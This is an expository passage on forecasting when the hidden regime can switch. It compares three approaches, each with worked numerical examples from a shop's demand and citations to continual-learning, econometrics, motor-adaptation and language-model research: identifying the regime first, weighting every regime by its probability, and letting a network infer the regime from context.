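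A good fit to one regime can also be misleading, because another regime may fit even better. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two normal distributions, both with mean 0. The inputs of one task have a standard deviation of 1, and those of all other tasks have a standard deviation of 0.1. An input of 0 is the most typical for the first task, but it is ten times as likely under the others. An input of 1 is less typical of the first task, yet almost certainly belongs to it. A classical result in statistics shows that the best test for whether an input belongs to the task uses the ratio of the two likelihoods. The cumulative-sum detector adds up the logarithms of such ratios over several days.

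Lin and colleagues' method, TPL, applies this to the connection that Kim and colleagues proved between task prediction and out-of-distribution detection. An ordinary detector has to distinguish its own task from everything else in the world, for which it has no data. In class-incremental learning the alternatives are the other known tasks, and TPL keeps a small sample of examples from each. For every task, TPL

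- measures how close the input is to the task's own classes, allowing for how much each class varies;
- measures how far the input is from the nearest saved examples of other tasks, and adds this to the first measure;
- combines the result with the strongest raw output of the task's classifier, so that a high value on either gives a high score.

TPL then converts the scores into probabilities, set so that nearly all the weight goes to one task, and multiplies them by the class probabilities within each task. Average final accuracy on five image benchmarks rose from 63.4% for the basic system to 71.3% with the likelihood ratio alone, and to 76.2% with the classifier's output added. A model trained on all the tasks together reached 81.3%. Halving the number of saved examples reduced TPL's accuracy only to 75.6%.

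Another way to use examples from other tasks is to train each classifier to recognise them as foreign. In *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024) add an "unknown" class to each task's classifier and choose the task whose classifier gives "unknown" the lowest probability. After each new task, they retrain all the classifiers on a balanced set of saved examples so the older ones also learn to reject the new task's pictures. They warn that similar tasks may still be hard to tell apart.

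### Building a predictor for each regime

The safest way to keep regimes from interfering with each other is to train a complete model for each. Expert Gate does this, and each network takes up about 220 megabytes. When a picture arrives, only the chosen network and the much smaller autoencoders have to be in memory.

Other systems share most of one network between regimes. TPL uses masks to prevent later training from changing the neurons that matter for each task, but later tasks can still use those neurons' outputs. Zhou and colleagues train only a classifier and a set of numbers that rescale the network's features, about 15,000 numbers per task.

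For large models, the usual choice is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, the adapter replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Only B and A change during training. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, in which A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, adds about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. The system can therefore store an adapter for each regime and switch between them without altering the original model.

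Separate predictors do have a drawback, which is that a rare regime may provide too little data for one. Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving the estimate for each regime towards the average of all similar regimes, and moving it further when the regime has fewer data. If n is the number of days of data, σ the standard deviation of daily demand and τ the standard deviation of the regimes' true averages, the regime's own data should get a weight of

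n / (n + σ²/τ²)

and the overall average should get the rest.

Suppose the supplier has many kinds of promotion, whose true averages vary around 140 with a standard deviation of 10. A new kind has run for four days with average sales of 160. Since σ is 20, the weight on the new promotion's own data is 4/(4 + 4), or one half, and the manager should forecast 150. The expected squared error of this forecast is 50, compared with 100 for using either the four days or the overall average alone. If sales still averaged 160 after 36 days, the weight would be 90% and the forecast 158.

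Neural systems share information between regimes in less exact ways. Before training a new network, Expert Gate estimates how related the new task is to each old one by checking how well the old autoencoders reconstruct the new data. It then starts from the network for the most related task. If the two tasks are similar enough, it also trains the new network to match the old network's outputs on the new data. This helped with related tasks but hurt with unrelated ones, such as flowers and cars.

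Too much separation can also do harm. Liu and colleagues studied a method that forces each new adapter to avoid the directions that earlier adapters used. When they removed this constraint, a measure of how much earlier training helped with the next task rose from 43.7 to 49.5. They ran this comparison on only one task order with one random seed, but the result fits partial pooling, since data from one regime can help with learning a related one.

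### From prompts to adapter routers

*Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced HiDe-Prompt, an image classification system that explicitly separates identifying the task from predicting within it. The system keeps a pre-trained network frozen and learns each new task through prompts, which here are small sets of trained numbers inserted into the network's layers. Earlier methods also chose a prompt for each input, usually by comparing the input's features with a stored key or average. Wang and colleagues found that these methods did much worse with networks pre-trained on unlabelled images, where one method identified the right task for less than 40% of inputs.

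HiDe-Prompt trains a prompt for each task, starting from the previous task's prompt and mixing in all the earlier ones. It also fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. When a new task arrives, pictures from earlier tasks are no longer available, so the system draws artificial features from the stored distributions and uses them to train a small classifier that identifies the task. To classify a picture, HiDe-Prompt computes its features without any prompt, uses them to identify the task, and runs the picture through the network again with that task's prompt.

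The last step departs from strict selection. The output layer covers the classes of all tasks, not just those of the chosen one, so a picture that gets the wrong prompt can still get the right label. Wang and colleagues tested each part's contribution on 100 classes of pictures divided into ten tasks. The improved prompts alone gave 78.9% accuracy with one of the networks pre-trained on unlabelled pictures. Adding the task classifier raised this to 80.8%, retraining the output layer instead raised it to 84.2%, and doing both raised it to 90.2%. Better identification therefore added about 2 points without the retrained output layer and 6 points with it.

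Wang and colleagues also built a version with adapters in place of prompts that was almost as accurate, and later systems for large language models mostly use adapters. *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mohta, Ak and colleagues, 2025) separates learning a skill from identifying the task. For each task, the system trains an adapter, freezes it, and then trains a routing vector for 100 steps to recognise the internal activity that the task produces. Neither step needs data from earlier tasks. When the model is in use, each layer compares its current activity with all the routing vectors and applies the adapter with the best match. It does this for every token, the small unit of text or image the model processes, so the choice of adapter can change partway through an answer.

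Mohta and colleagues report results close to those of a model trained on all tasks together. Each routing vector learns only from its own task, and nothing in the training makes the scores of different vectors comparable, which may be a weakness. Expert Gate avoided a similar problem by giving all its autoencoders the same scaling. CoDe-LoRA, the 2026 system by Liu and colleagues, uses prototypes instead of trained routing vectors and chooses one adapter for the whole input.

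### Separating "what" from "how"

The same division has been useful in models of how brains learn. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (October 2025), Shan, Sun and Duncker described a system with one module that infers what to compute and another that learns how to compute it. They tested it on six tasks common in neuroscience. In four, the system must respond either towards a stimulus or in the opposite direction, with the stimulus still visible or only remembered. In the other two, it compares two stimuli and responds towards the stronger or the weaker.

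Each task is a sequence of phases, such as waiting, seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding. The phases serve as regimes, and several tasks share them. The "what" module is a probabilistic model that learns, one trial at a time, the order of the phases in each task and the inputs and correct responses in each phase. It then estimates the probability of each phase at every moment. The "how" module is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from moment to moment. It has a separate set of weights for each phase and combines these sets in proportion to the phases' probabilities.

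After learning the six tasks one after another, the system still performed well on the earlier ones. An ordinary recurrent network quickly forgot them, as did a network with a similar two-module design that trained both modules together. This suggests that separate modules are not enough to prevent forgetting if a single training process can change both. When Shan and colleagues moved the system to a new task before it had mastered the previous one, its performance on the previous task kept improving if the two tasks shared phases.

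To test whether the system could reuse what it had learned, Shan and colleagues trained it on three tasks that together contained all the phases of a fourth. The fourth task required it to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. It had already learned each of these skills in a separate task. For the fourth task, they froze the recurrent network and let only the "what" module learn. After 40 trials, the system was about 83% accurate. Three other methods, which could change the whole network, reached only 53% to 64% after 512 trials.

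This is good evidence that separate predictors can be reused in new combinations, but the identification problem was easier than it usually is in practice. The system received the name of the task, even during testing, and only had to infer the phase. It treated waiting and remembering as one phase because both produce the same inputs and correct responses. Because the system blends the phases' weights, the experiment supports separating identification from prediction more than it supports choosing a single regime.

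### Doubt and blurred edges

The main objection to identifying the regime first is that choosing a single regime discards information about how uncertain the choice was. When the manager's running total is 4.5, she forecasts 100 units, and when it is 4.7, she forecasts 140, although the evidence has barely changed. If she weighted both curves by their probabilities, her forecast would change gradually.

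Real regimes may also lack sharp boundaries. A promotion can fade as the supplier takes down its posters, and some days will then resemble neither regime. Some of the pictures that Expert Gate sent to the wrong network showed indoor scenes with people in them, which could reasonably count as either scenes or actions. In such cases, there is no single right answer about which regime is active.

Supporters of identification have responded by allowing more than one model to be used when the regime is uncertain. Aljundi and colleagues let Expert Gate use every network whose task had a probability above 10%. This affected 3.7% of the pictures and raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.2%. But they scored only the answer from the network for each picture's labelled task, so using extra networks could raise measured accuracy but not lower it. In practice, a user would still have to choose among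 the networks' answers.

CoDe-LoRA has a clearer rule for doubtful cases. It uses the router's chosen adapter only if the input's similarity to the prototype exceeds 0.75, and otherwise uses a shared adapter that combines knowledge from all tasks. On a long sequence of tasks, average accuracy was 76.5% with the separate adapters alone, 65.0% with the shared adapter alone and 79.1% with both. The shared adapter presumably helped despite its lower accuracy because it handled the inputs for which the router's choice was least reliable.

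Another reply is that many decisions are all-or-nothing. The manager either hires an extra assistant for the whole week or doesn't. Engelund's work supports this point, but it also shows that the choice can wait, because the investor in Engelund's method keeps updating the full set of probabilities until the moment of acting. The manager can therefore average her two demand curves, without choosing between them, and still decide whether to hire the assistant.

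## The case for weighing every regime by its probability

A forecaster seldom knows for certain which regime is active, so supporters of soft weighting say she should combine the predictors of all regimes, weighting each by its regime's probability, rather than choose one. They also say she should divide new data among the predictors in the same proportions, so that an ambiguous day changes each predictor a little. Jacobs and colleagues' gating network weighted its experts this way but did not use the history, whereas Hamilton's filter computes its weights from the whole series of past outcomes.

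### Hamilton's filter in the shop

The filter repeats two steps each day. The first is the Bayesian mixture's update, in which the manager multiplies each regime's probability by the height of its demand curve at today's sales and rescales the results. The second step allows for a switch overnight, much as Fixed Share does. If p is the probability that a promotion is on today, the probability for tomorrow is

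0.95 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

Suppose she starts from even odds and sells 130 units. At 130, the promotion curve is 2.72 times as high as the ordinary curve, so the probability of a promotion today rises to 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The second step lowers it to 71% for tomorrow, and her forecast is 0.71 × 140 + 0.29 × 100, or about 128 units. Tomorrow she will start from 71% instead of even odds. She doesn't need to keep her past sales, because that probability already contains all their information about the regime.

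The next table shows the filter applied to the week when the cumulative-sum detector raised its alarm on Friday. The filter starts from even odds on Monday morning.

| Day | Sales | Probability of a promotion today | Filter's forecast for the next day | Detector's forecast for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 104 | 17% | 108 | 100 |
| Tuesday | 97 | 2% | 103 | 100 |
| Wednesday | 131 | 19% | 109 | 100 |
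| Thursday | 152 | 87% | 133 | 100 |
| Friday | 138 | 97% | 137 | 140 |

On Friday the shop sold 138 units. The filter's forecast was 5 units too low and the detector's was 38 too low. The filter reacts faster because it has no threshold to cross, but this also makes its forecasts slightly too high on ordinary days.

The filter also let Hamilton estimate the regimes' averages and the switching probabilities. Before rescaling, the two products in the first step add up to the height of the manager's combined forecast curve at today's sales. Her log loss for the day is the negative logarithm of that sum, so he could search for the averages and probabilities with the smallest total log loss on past data.

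### What each forecast costs

After sales of 130, the manager could make four different forecasts for tomorrow.

| Forecast | Units | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle regime | 100 or 140, whichever is right | 400 |
| Soft weighting | 128 | 731 |
| Pooled predictor | 120 | 800 |
| Hard selection | 140 | 867 |

Daily noise contributes 20², or 400, to every row. The rest comes from the distance between the forecast and the active regime's average. Hard selection adds nothing if the promotion is on and 40², or 1,600, if it isn't. The probability that the promotion is off is 29%, so hard selection adds 467 on average. The pooled forecast is 20 units from the right average in either regime and always adds 400. The weighted forecast is about 12 units off in a promotion and 28 units off on an ordinary day, which adds 331 on average.

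Let e be the probability that the chosen regime is wrong. Hard selection adds 1,600 × e and the pooled forecast adds 400, so hard selection does better only if e is below a quarter. Soft weighting adds 1,600 × e × (1 − e), which is never more than either of the others. It gives the same forecast as pooling when e is one half, and the same forecast as hard selection when e is zero.

The limit of a quarter holds for any gap between the two averages, because both penalties grow with the square of the gap, but it assumes that the regimes are equally common. If promotions ran on only 10% of days, the pooled forecast would be 104 and its average penalty would be only 144. Hard selection would then beat the pooled forecast only if it chose the wrong regime less than 9% of the time.

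Sales of 130 leave the manager less sure of the regime than sales on most days do. If she judges the regime from today's sales alone, hard selection is wrong about tomorrow's regime 19% of the time across all days. Its average squared error is about 709, compared with 800 for the pooled forecast and 622 for soft weighting. When today's sales clearly indicate the regime, hard selection does almost as well as soft weighting. After sales of 160, for example, its expected squared error is 506, compared with 499 for soft weighting.

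Hard selection can also understate risk. Suppose the probability of a promotion is 20% and the manager wants at most a 5% chance of running out of stock. If she uses only the ordinary curve, she orders 133 units, and her real chance of running out is about 17%. If she weighted both curves by their probabilities, she would order about 154.

### Weighing the possible dates of the last switch

Hamilton's filter needs a list of regimes. *Bayesian online changepoint detection*, by Adams and MacKay (2007), applies the same idea to a different unknown, the time since the last switch, or "run length". The method keeps a probability for every possible run length, each with its own forecast based only on the data since that switch. When a new outcome arrives, the method multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that outcome under the corresponding forecast. It also moves a fixed share of the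 total probability to the possibility that a new regime has just begun.

Suppose each of the shop's regimes has its own average daily sales, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 30, and that a switch occurs on 1 day in 20. The present regime has lasted ten days, with average sales of 100 units. The manager then sells 150 units on each of the next two days.

After the first of these days, the probability that a new regime has begun is 25%. After the second, there is a 67% probability that it began on the first day and an 8% probability that it began on the second. Assuming no switch, the forecast is now about 109 units, because it averages the two busy days with the ten quiet ones. Assuming a switch on the first day, it is about 145. Weighted by their probabilities, and allowing for another switch overnight, the forecasts average 134.

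This method can adapt to a regime that has never occurred, but it doesn't reuse earlier estimates when a regime returns. When last month's promotion comes back, the manager has to estimate its average again. The number of possible dates also grows by one each day, so programs usually drop those with negligible probability.

### Sharing out past observations

Soft weighting also matters for estimating the predictors. Suppose the manager has a long record of sales but no note of which days had promotions. If she counts every day above 120 as a promotion day, the averages of her two groups will be about 143 and 97. This exaggerates the difference, because she counts the busiest ordinary days as promotion days and the quietest promotion days as ordinary ones. If she counts each day towards both averages, in proportion to the regimes' probabilities given that day's sales, she gets the correct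 140 and 100.

She needs the demand curves to calculate those probabilities, but her estimates of the curves depend on the probabilities. The usual solution is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations until the answers stop changing.

The standard forecast then weights each regime's estimated average by that regime's probability tomorrow. Any such forecast is a weighted average of past observations. To improve on the standard forecast, Boot and Pick (2014), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, derive the weights that minimize the expected squared error.

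Boot and Pick begin with a case in which the forecaster knows every regime, past and future. The standard forecast for a promotion day then uses only past promotion days. They show that ordinary days should also get a little weight, because the extra data reduce the noise by more than they distort the average. With 50 past days, only five of them promotions, this form of partial pooling lowers the expected squared error by 7% if the regimes' averages differ by half a standard deviation. The gain is 0.8% if they differ by two standard deviations, as in the shop. The gain disappears as the record grows.

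Weighting by probability can bias forecasts when past regimes are uncertain too. Suppose the manager uses hints from the supplier's driver to assign half of her past days an 80% probability of a promotion and the other half 20%. If her probabilities are right, the first group averages 132 units and the second 108. Weighting each day by its probability gives her estimated averages of 127 for promotion days and 113 for ordinary days. These estimates are too close together because each includes many days from the other regime. For another day with an 80% probability of a promotion, she would forecast 124 units, although such days average 132.

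Boot and Pick's weights correct this dilution by separating the regimes more sharply than the standard weights do. In a long record, theirs fall entirely on the days with an 80% probability and give a forecast of 132. The standard forecast would settle at 124, and more data would not remove that error.

However, the derivation takes the probabilities as given, and in the example they come from the driver's hints. If the manager calculates them from sales, high sales on a given day raise the probability that it was a promotion day. This offsets the dilution, which is why the earlier calculation gave exactly 140 and 100. With a correct model and a long enough record, the new weights would not improve on the standard forecast. The case for using them in ordinary practice therefore depends on how they perform with limited data or an imperfect model.

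Boot and Pick tested the new weights on simulated series of 100 observations with two regimes. Where the regimes were hardest to identify, the weights lowered the squared error by 10.8% when the regimes' averages were three standard deviations apart and by 3.9% when they were two apart. At one standard deviation, the error rose by 2.4% because mistakes in estimating the model outweighed the benefit.

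They also used a three-regime model to forecast growth in American national product for 124 quarters, from 1983 to 2014. The weights for known regimes brought no improvement, but two versions that allowed for uncertainty lowered the squared error by 3.0% and 4.1%. The better version's error was also 4.2% lower than that of a simple model without regimes, though not statistically significantly so. *Forecasting with Markov switching models*, a short summary of this work, attributes the poor record of such forecasts largely to the choice of test period.

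### Regimes that differ in risk

Regimes can differ in how unpredictable demand is, as well as in its average. Suppose demand averages 120 in both regimes, with a standard deviation of 20 in a calm regime and 40 in an erratic one. The manager's best single forecast is 120 whatever the probabilities. But her chance of selling more than 180 units is 0.1% in the calm regime and 6.7% in the erratic one. If the erratic regime has a probability of 30%, the combined chance is 2.1%.

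*DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) presents a forecasting system for such cases. One network processes the recent data and feeds several outputs. One output forecasts the average, which all regimes share. Another, the gate, gives each candidate regime a probability. The regimes differ in the typical size of the forecast errors, how often extreme errors occur and how errors at different times are related.

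Wood and colleagues separate the gate from the forecast of the average because two recent histories can lead to the same expected outcome but very different risks. A system that gives only one measure of uncertainty makes it hard to tell a poor forecast of the average from a noisy regime. In their model, the shared forecast captures trends and cycles, while each regime describes a kind of risk. Each regime can also shift the average by a small constant, so the separation isn't complete.

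The gate calculates the weights from the recent data and how far ahead the forecast is, instead of using fixed switching probabilities. A shock can therefore dominate the forecast for the next few hours while a calmer regime dominates the forecast for next week. The system starts with a fixed number of candidate regimes and learns to use only some of them, and for road traffic it used a few of 16.

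Wood and colleagues tested the system on ten datasets, including electricity use, illness, exchange rates and share prices, with three different networks for processing the recent data. They compared each version with one that used the same network but forecast a single bell-like curve with adjustable tails. On average, the system's log loss was 20.3% lower and its squared error 4.7% lower. Its continuous ranked probability score, which measures how close the whole forecast distribution is to the outcome, improved by 3.0%.

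The first of these figures makes the improvement look larger than it is. The log loss for a quantity such as electricity use can be zero or negative depending on the units, so a small change can be a large percentage. With PatchTST, the network used for the main results, the average improvement was 0.064 nats, mostly from the electricity and illness data. The simpler system was slightly better on three of the ten datasets. With TimeMixer, another of the networks, squared error was 1.7% higher than the simpler system's.

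Further tests support the design more clearly. When Wood and colleagues reduced the system to a single regime, log loss rose by 74% and squared error by 9.5%. Removing the shared network's forecast of the average raised squared error by 23.5%. Making all regimes share the same noise settings raised log loss by 8.3% but lowered squared error by about 1%. This fits the regimes' purpose of describing risk rather than the average.

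### Weighing memories in the brain

People also have to infer regimes when they move. Someone who has learned to push against a sideways force must work out on each new attempt whether the force is still there. In the COIN model (for "contextual inference") of Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), the learner keeps a separate motor memory for each regime, infers each regime's probability from movement errors and other cues, and combines the memories weighted by those probabilities. The learner also updates several memories at once, each in proportion to its regime's probability.

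*Structuring the World* (Tabas, Fiser and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to distinguish "proper" learning, which creates or changes a memory, from "apparent" learning, which changes only how strongly each memory affects behaviour. In the shop, the manager's forecast rose from 109 for Thursday to 133 for Friday, although her figures for the two regimes stayed the same. An observer who saw only her forecasts might think she had learned something new about promotions.

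One phenomenon that the model explains is spontaneous recovery. Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2023), in *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, describe the typical experiment. Participants reach for a target while holding the handle of a robotic arm, and go through four stages:

- The arm exerts no force.
- It pushes the hand to one side until participants have learned to compensate.
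- It pushes in the opposite direction.
- It holds the hand on a straight path, so that participants make no errors, and measures how hard they push sideways.

In the last stage, participants begin to push as if the first force had returned, although nothing has taught them to do so.

A simple example shows how changing weights could cause this. Suppose a participant has learned to push with 10 newtons against the first force and 10 newtons the other way against the second. At the end of the third stage, the second force has a probability of 90%, and the first force and no force have 5% each. The combined push is 8.5 newtons against the second force. The straight-path trials give little evidence about the force, so the probabilities drift back towards how common each regime has been overall. If they reach 50% for the first force, 35% for no force and 15% for the second, the participant will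 push with 3.5 newtons against the first force, even though no memory has changed.

Evoked recovery is a stronger version of the same effect. The first force returns for a few trials during the last stage, and participants quickly resume much of their old response. In the example, if those trials raised the first force's probability to 95%, the push would rise above 9 newtons.

Spontaneous recovery alone does not show that people infer regimes. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* (2022) notes that a model with several learning and forgetting rates can also produce it. A slow process learns the first force, and a fast process then learns the second. During the straight-path trials, the fast process forgets first, and the slow process again determines the response. Evoked recovery is harder for such a model to explain, because a few trials should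 produce little new learning.

*Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (Sharma, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival model from control theory. The model combines a fast reaction to errors, an estimator of any lasting disturbance, and a slower component that gradually takes over what the estimator has learned. It can also switch abruptly between components, for example when the cursor disappears or the instructions change. The model therefore still allows people to change their response without new learning, but it does not need a set of probabilities to explain how.

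Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel used a simplified COIN model to simulate four earlier experiments. In a preliminary simulation, the regime changed after 20 trials. The simulated participants switched at once when cues were clear and more slowly when there were no cues. When their perception was also noisy, some missed the change entirely. The same mechanism explained why people switch faster between large adaptations than between small ones.

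The comparison with the earlier experiments was qualitative, so these results are weaker evidence than a close numerical fit would be. Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel also assumed that participants knew how many regimes there were and how often the regimes switched, whereas the full COIN model has to infer both.

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*. Participants reached for a target without seeing their hand, while a cursor showed its position rotated by some angle. Wang and colleagues distinguished two kinds of unconscious learning. One adjusts where people aim, and they isolated it by delaying the cursor by 1.5 seconds. The other recalibrates how the body carries out a movement, and they isolated it by telling participants to ignore a cursor that always missed the target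 by the same angle, however they moved.

In one experiment, participants adapted over 100 trials with three one-minute breaks. In the group with delayed feedback, adaptation fell by 6.8 degrees after the first break but by only about 2 degrees after each of the others. In the group with the fixed cursor, it fell by about 4 degrees after every break. The COIN model predicts the first group's pattern. In that model, a break makes people less sure which regime is active, but the drop shrinks as training makes the rotated regime more familiar. A rival model based on the cerebellum, in which one layer of memory fades quickly, predicts the constant drop.

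The two kinds of learning also differed when the same 30-degree rotation returned after a period without it. People with delayed feedback adapted faster the second time, as COIN predicts, while those with the fixed cursor adapted more slowly. This suggests that soft weighting may describe how people choose an action but not how the body keeps its movements accurate.

Wang and colleagues could not, however, apply COIN to the fixed cursor, because the model infers the rotation from the relation between the hand and the cursor, and a fixed cursor has no such relation to the hand. COIN also failed when the rotation grew gradually. It predicts that people will attribute a gradual change to the outside world and stop compensating as soon as they are told to reach straight for the target, but participants still missed by 10 to 14 degrees.

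The model's most unusual claim, that people express and update several memories at the same time, still needs a direct test. Tabas and colleagues, who include one of COIN's inventors, note that this claim seems to conflict with the standard view that only one memory is active at a time. They also concede that nobody yet knows which neural circuits would carry out the inference.

### When the probabilities are wrong

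Critics object that the weights are only as accurate as the regimes and switching rates used to calculate them. In the shop example, small errors in the weights add little to the forecast error. If the manager's probability of a promotion is off by d, her forecast is off by 40 × d units, which adds 1,600 × d² to her expected squared error. Suppose she sells 130 units and believes that regimes switch on 20% of days when the true rate is 5%. Her probability of a promotion tomorrow will be 64% instead of 71%, and her expected squared error will rise from 731 to 739.

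Overconfidence increases the error more. If she put the probability at 99%, the expected squared error would be 858, almost as high as for hard selection, which in effect uses a probability of 100%. Too little confidence can make soft weighting worse than hard selection. If the true probability is 95% but she believes it is 60%, soft weighting has an expected squared error of 672, compared with 480 for choosing the promotion curve.

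A wrong switching rate can also do more harm over time than on a single day. If the manager believes that regimes switch on only 1 day in 1,000, a long ordinary period lowers the probability of a promotion to about 0.1%. She then needs about three and a half days of typical promotion sales to reach even odds, instead of one and a half.

She can estimate the rate from her records, but switches are rare. Even if she could see every one, 100 days would contain only about five, and her estimate of a 5% rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 days this falls to 0.7 points. Learning what makes a switch more likely is harder still. In *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter*, Okuyama, Schaffland and colleagues (2025) extended the filter so that switching probabilities could depend on a person's changing moods and stable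 traits. They applied it to 119 mathematics students who might decide to drop out. In simulations, the filter forecast the regimes accurately, but the data gave little information about how changes in a person's state affected the chance of a switch. The accurate forecasts suggest that soft weighting can work without precise knowledge of why regimes change.

An incomplete list of regimes is more dangerous because the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the shop's only competitor burns down and the manager sells 200 units. Starting from even odds, the filter gives a promotion a probability of more than 99.9%, although sales that high occur on only about 1 promotion day in 740. Both demand curves are very low at 200, a sign that neither regime fits, but rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes this information. She has to check the height of the curves separately.

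## The case for one network that infers the regime from context

Soft weighting requires someone to specify what a regime is and how to update the regimes' probabilities. The third view leaves this to a single neural network with memory. The network is trained only to predict the next item in sequences from many regimes, without labels for which regime produced a sequence or when the regime changed. Supporters expect it to learn both to identify the regime and to predict within it, because the best prediction depends on the active regime and recent items are evidence of which regime is active.

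The manager could collect thousands of sales histories from other shops, with promotions starting and ending at different times, and train a network to forecast each day's sales from the days before. She would then give the trained network her own recent sales without changing its weights. Any adjustment to her shop would have to come from the figures in its input, a process called in-context learning.

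### Why prediction alone leads to Bayesian weights

Genewein and colleagues explain why this can work. Each round of training draws a source at random, generates a sequence from it, and changes the network's weights slightly to lower the log loss on that sequence. Because the network doesn't receive the name of the source, its training data come from a mixture. The probability of a sequence x₁…xₙ in that mixture is

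ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ_τ ψ(τ) × τ(x₁…xₙ)

where ψ(τ) is the probability of drawing source τ, and τ(x₁…xₙ) is the probability of the sequence under that source. If the network gives sequences the probabilities ρ, its average extra log loss compared with the mixture is KL(ξ ‖ ρ). This is zero only if ρ and ξ are the same, so the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the Bayesian mixture.

The formula has no separate step for inferring the source, but the mixture's predictions include that inference. Suppose that half of the training sequences come from a source that produces 80% ones and the other half from a source that produces 20% ones. If a sequence starts with a one, the probability that it came from the first source is 80%, so the next item is a one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. After two ones the correct forecast rises to 76%, and after five it is almost 80%. A network that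 minimises log loss has to match these figures, but it could do so without representing the sources. For example, half of the training sequences start with a one and 34% start with two ones, so 34/50, or 68%, of the sequences that start with a one have another one next.

The argument holds only if some setting of the network's weights produces the mixture's predictions and training finds that setting. The theory doesn't guarantee either condition for a real network.

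The network also needs memory. Without it, the forecast for a given step is the same whatever came before. In the example, the best such forecast is 50%, which adds an average of 0.19 nats of loss per item compared with knowing the source. The mixture's extra loss is at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) over the whole sequence, and the memoryless predictor's average extra loss exceeds that after four items.

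Genewein and colleagues prove that this limitation is general. Whichever source is active, the mixture's forecasts approach that source's true probabilities. To match the mixture in both cases, a memoryless predictor would have to approach both 80% and 20% with the same forecasts, which is impossible. Making the network larger doesn't help. The argument also applies to a predictor that remembers only a fixed number of recent items, although a longer window should allow a better approximation. The gating network of Jacobs and colleagues had this limitation.

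### A test with hidden switches

To find out whether real networks reach the optimum, Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds on sequences of 256 zeros and ones. At each hidden switch, the probability of a one changed to a new random value. For a predictor that knows when the switches occur, the best forecast is a simple count:

(ones since the last switch + ½) / (items since the last switch + 1)

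After three ones in four items, for example, the predicted probability that the next item is a one is 3.5/5, or 70%. This predictor's loss is the loss achievable with perfect knowledge of the switch times.

If the switch times are unknown, the Bayesian mixture has to average over all the ways of cutting the sequence into segments. There are 2²⁵⁵ of them for 256 items. Exact algorithms that do this quickly are known only for particular assumptions about when switches occur, and Genewein and colleagues used two of these as yardsticks:

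- Partition Tree Weighting (PTW) assumes that the sequence has a switch at its midpoint with probability one half. If it does, each half has a switch at its own midpoint with probability one half, and so on. A sequence of 256 items then has four switches on average.
- LIN, named for its linear memory use, assumes that a switch becomes less likely the longer a segment has lasted. The probability is 50% after one item and 5% after ten.

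The networks included a basic recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with cells that retain information for longer), versions of both with an added memory stack, and a transformer, which has direct access to all earlier items. Genewein and colleagues trained each kind from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 new sequences.

| Timing of switches in training and testing | Yardstick | Result |
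|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Predictor that knows the switch times | The networks matched it quite reliably |
| PTW's assumption | PTW, which is optimal here | The best run of each network came close, with the basic recurrent network slightly worse |
| LIN's assumption | LIN, which is optimal here | Every network matched it almost exactly in every run |
| Random segment lengths, all equally likely | LIN, since no exact algorithm is known | The networks did better than LIN |

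When switches came at fixed intervals, the networks learned to anticipate them and so avoided the loss usually incurred while detecting a switch. The last row matters most in practice because it shows that a network can learn to predict well from samples even when nobody has worked out the right algorithm.

The networks also learned the assumptions in their training data, which made their predictions worse when the data changed. When Genewein and colleagues tested the PTW-trained networks on data with random segment lengths, most were slightly more robust than PTW, but those that had matched PTW best were the least robust. Networks trained on LIN's data degraded about as much as LIN did.

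All the networks also got worse when the test sequences were up to 16 times as long as those in training, though the LSTMs declined least. On one 512-item sequence with no switch, an LSTM's forecasts were worst around item 128, where a switch was most likely in its training data. A transformer predicted poorly after item 256, where its training sequences had ended.

These results show that the networks predict like a Bayesian mixture, but not how they do it. The test was also limited to binary data, where identification is unusually hard because a single item contains little information about its source. Genewein and colleagues note that a single frame of a video game is often enough to identify the game. They are optimistic that networks would do as well on richer data, but call this speculative because there is usually no exact algorithm to compare the networks with.

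### Language models and hidden concepts

Language models are the most widely used networks of this kind. They are pre-trained to predict text in a huge collection of documents, and can then often do a new task after reading a few examples in the prompt. In 2021 it was unclear why, since nobody had trained them to learn from examples in a prompt.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposed that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. In this theory, each training document comes from one concept, and the model has to infer that concept to continue the document well. A short biography, for instance, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads to "Polish". The formula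 for the probability of an output is the same as for regimes, with concepts in their place.

But prompts don't read like ordinary documents. A biography of Einstein doesn't normally continue with Gandhi's name after "German". Xie and colleagues therefore compare the evidence each example provides for the right concept with the error these odd transitions can introduce. Suppose each example provides 3 nats of evidence against a rival concept and the odd transitions can cancel at most 1 nat of it. The rival then loses at least 2 nats per example on average, and after five examples its odds have fallen by a factor of about 22,000. If the evidence exceeds the possible error for every rival, the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they add evidence, while the error from the transitions stays about the same.

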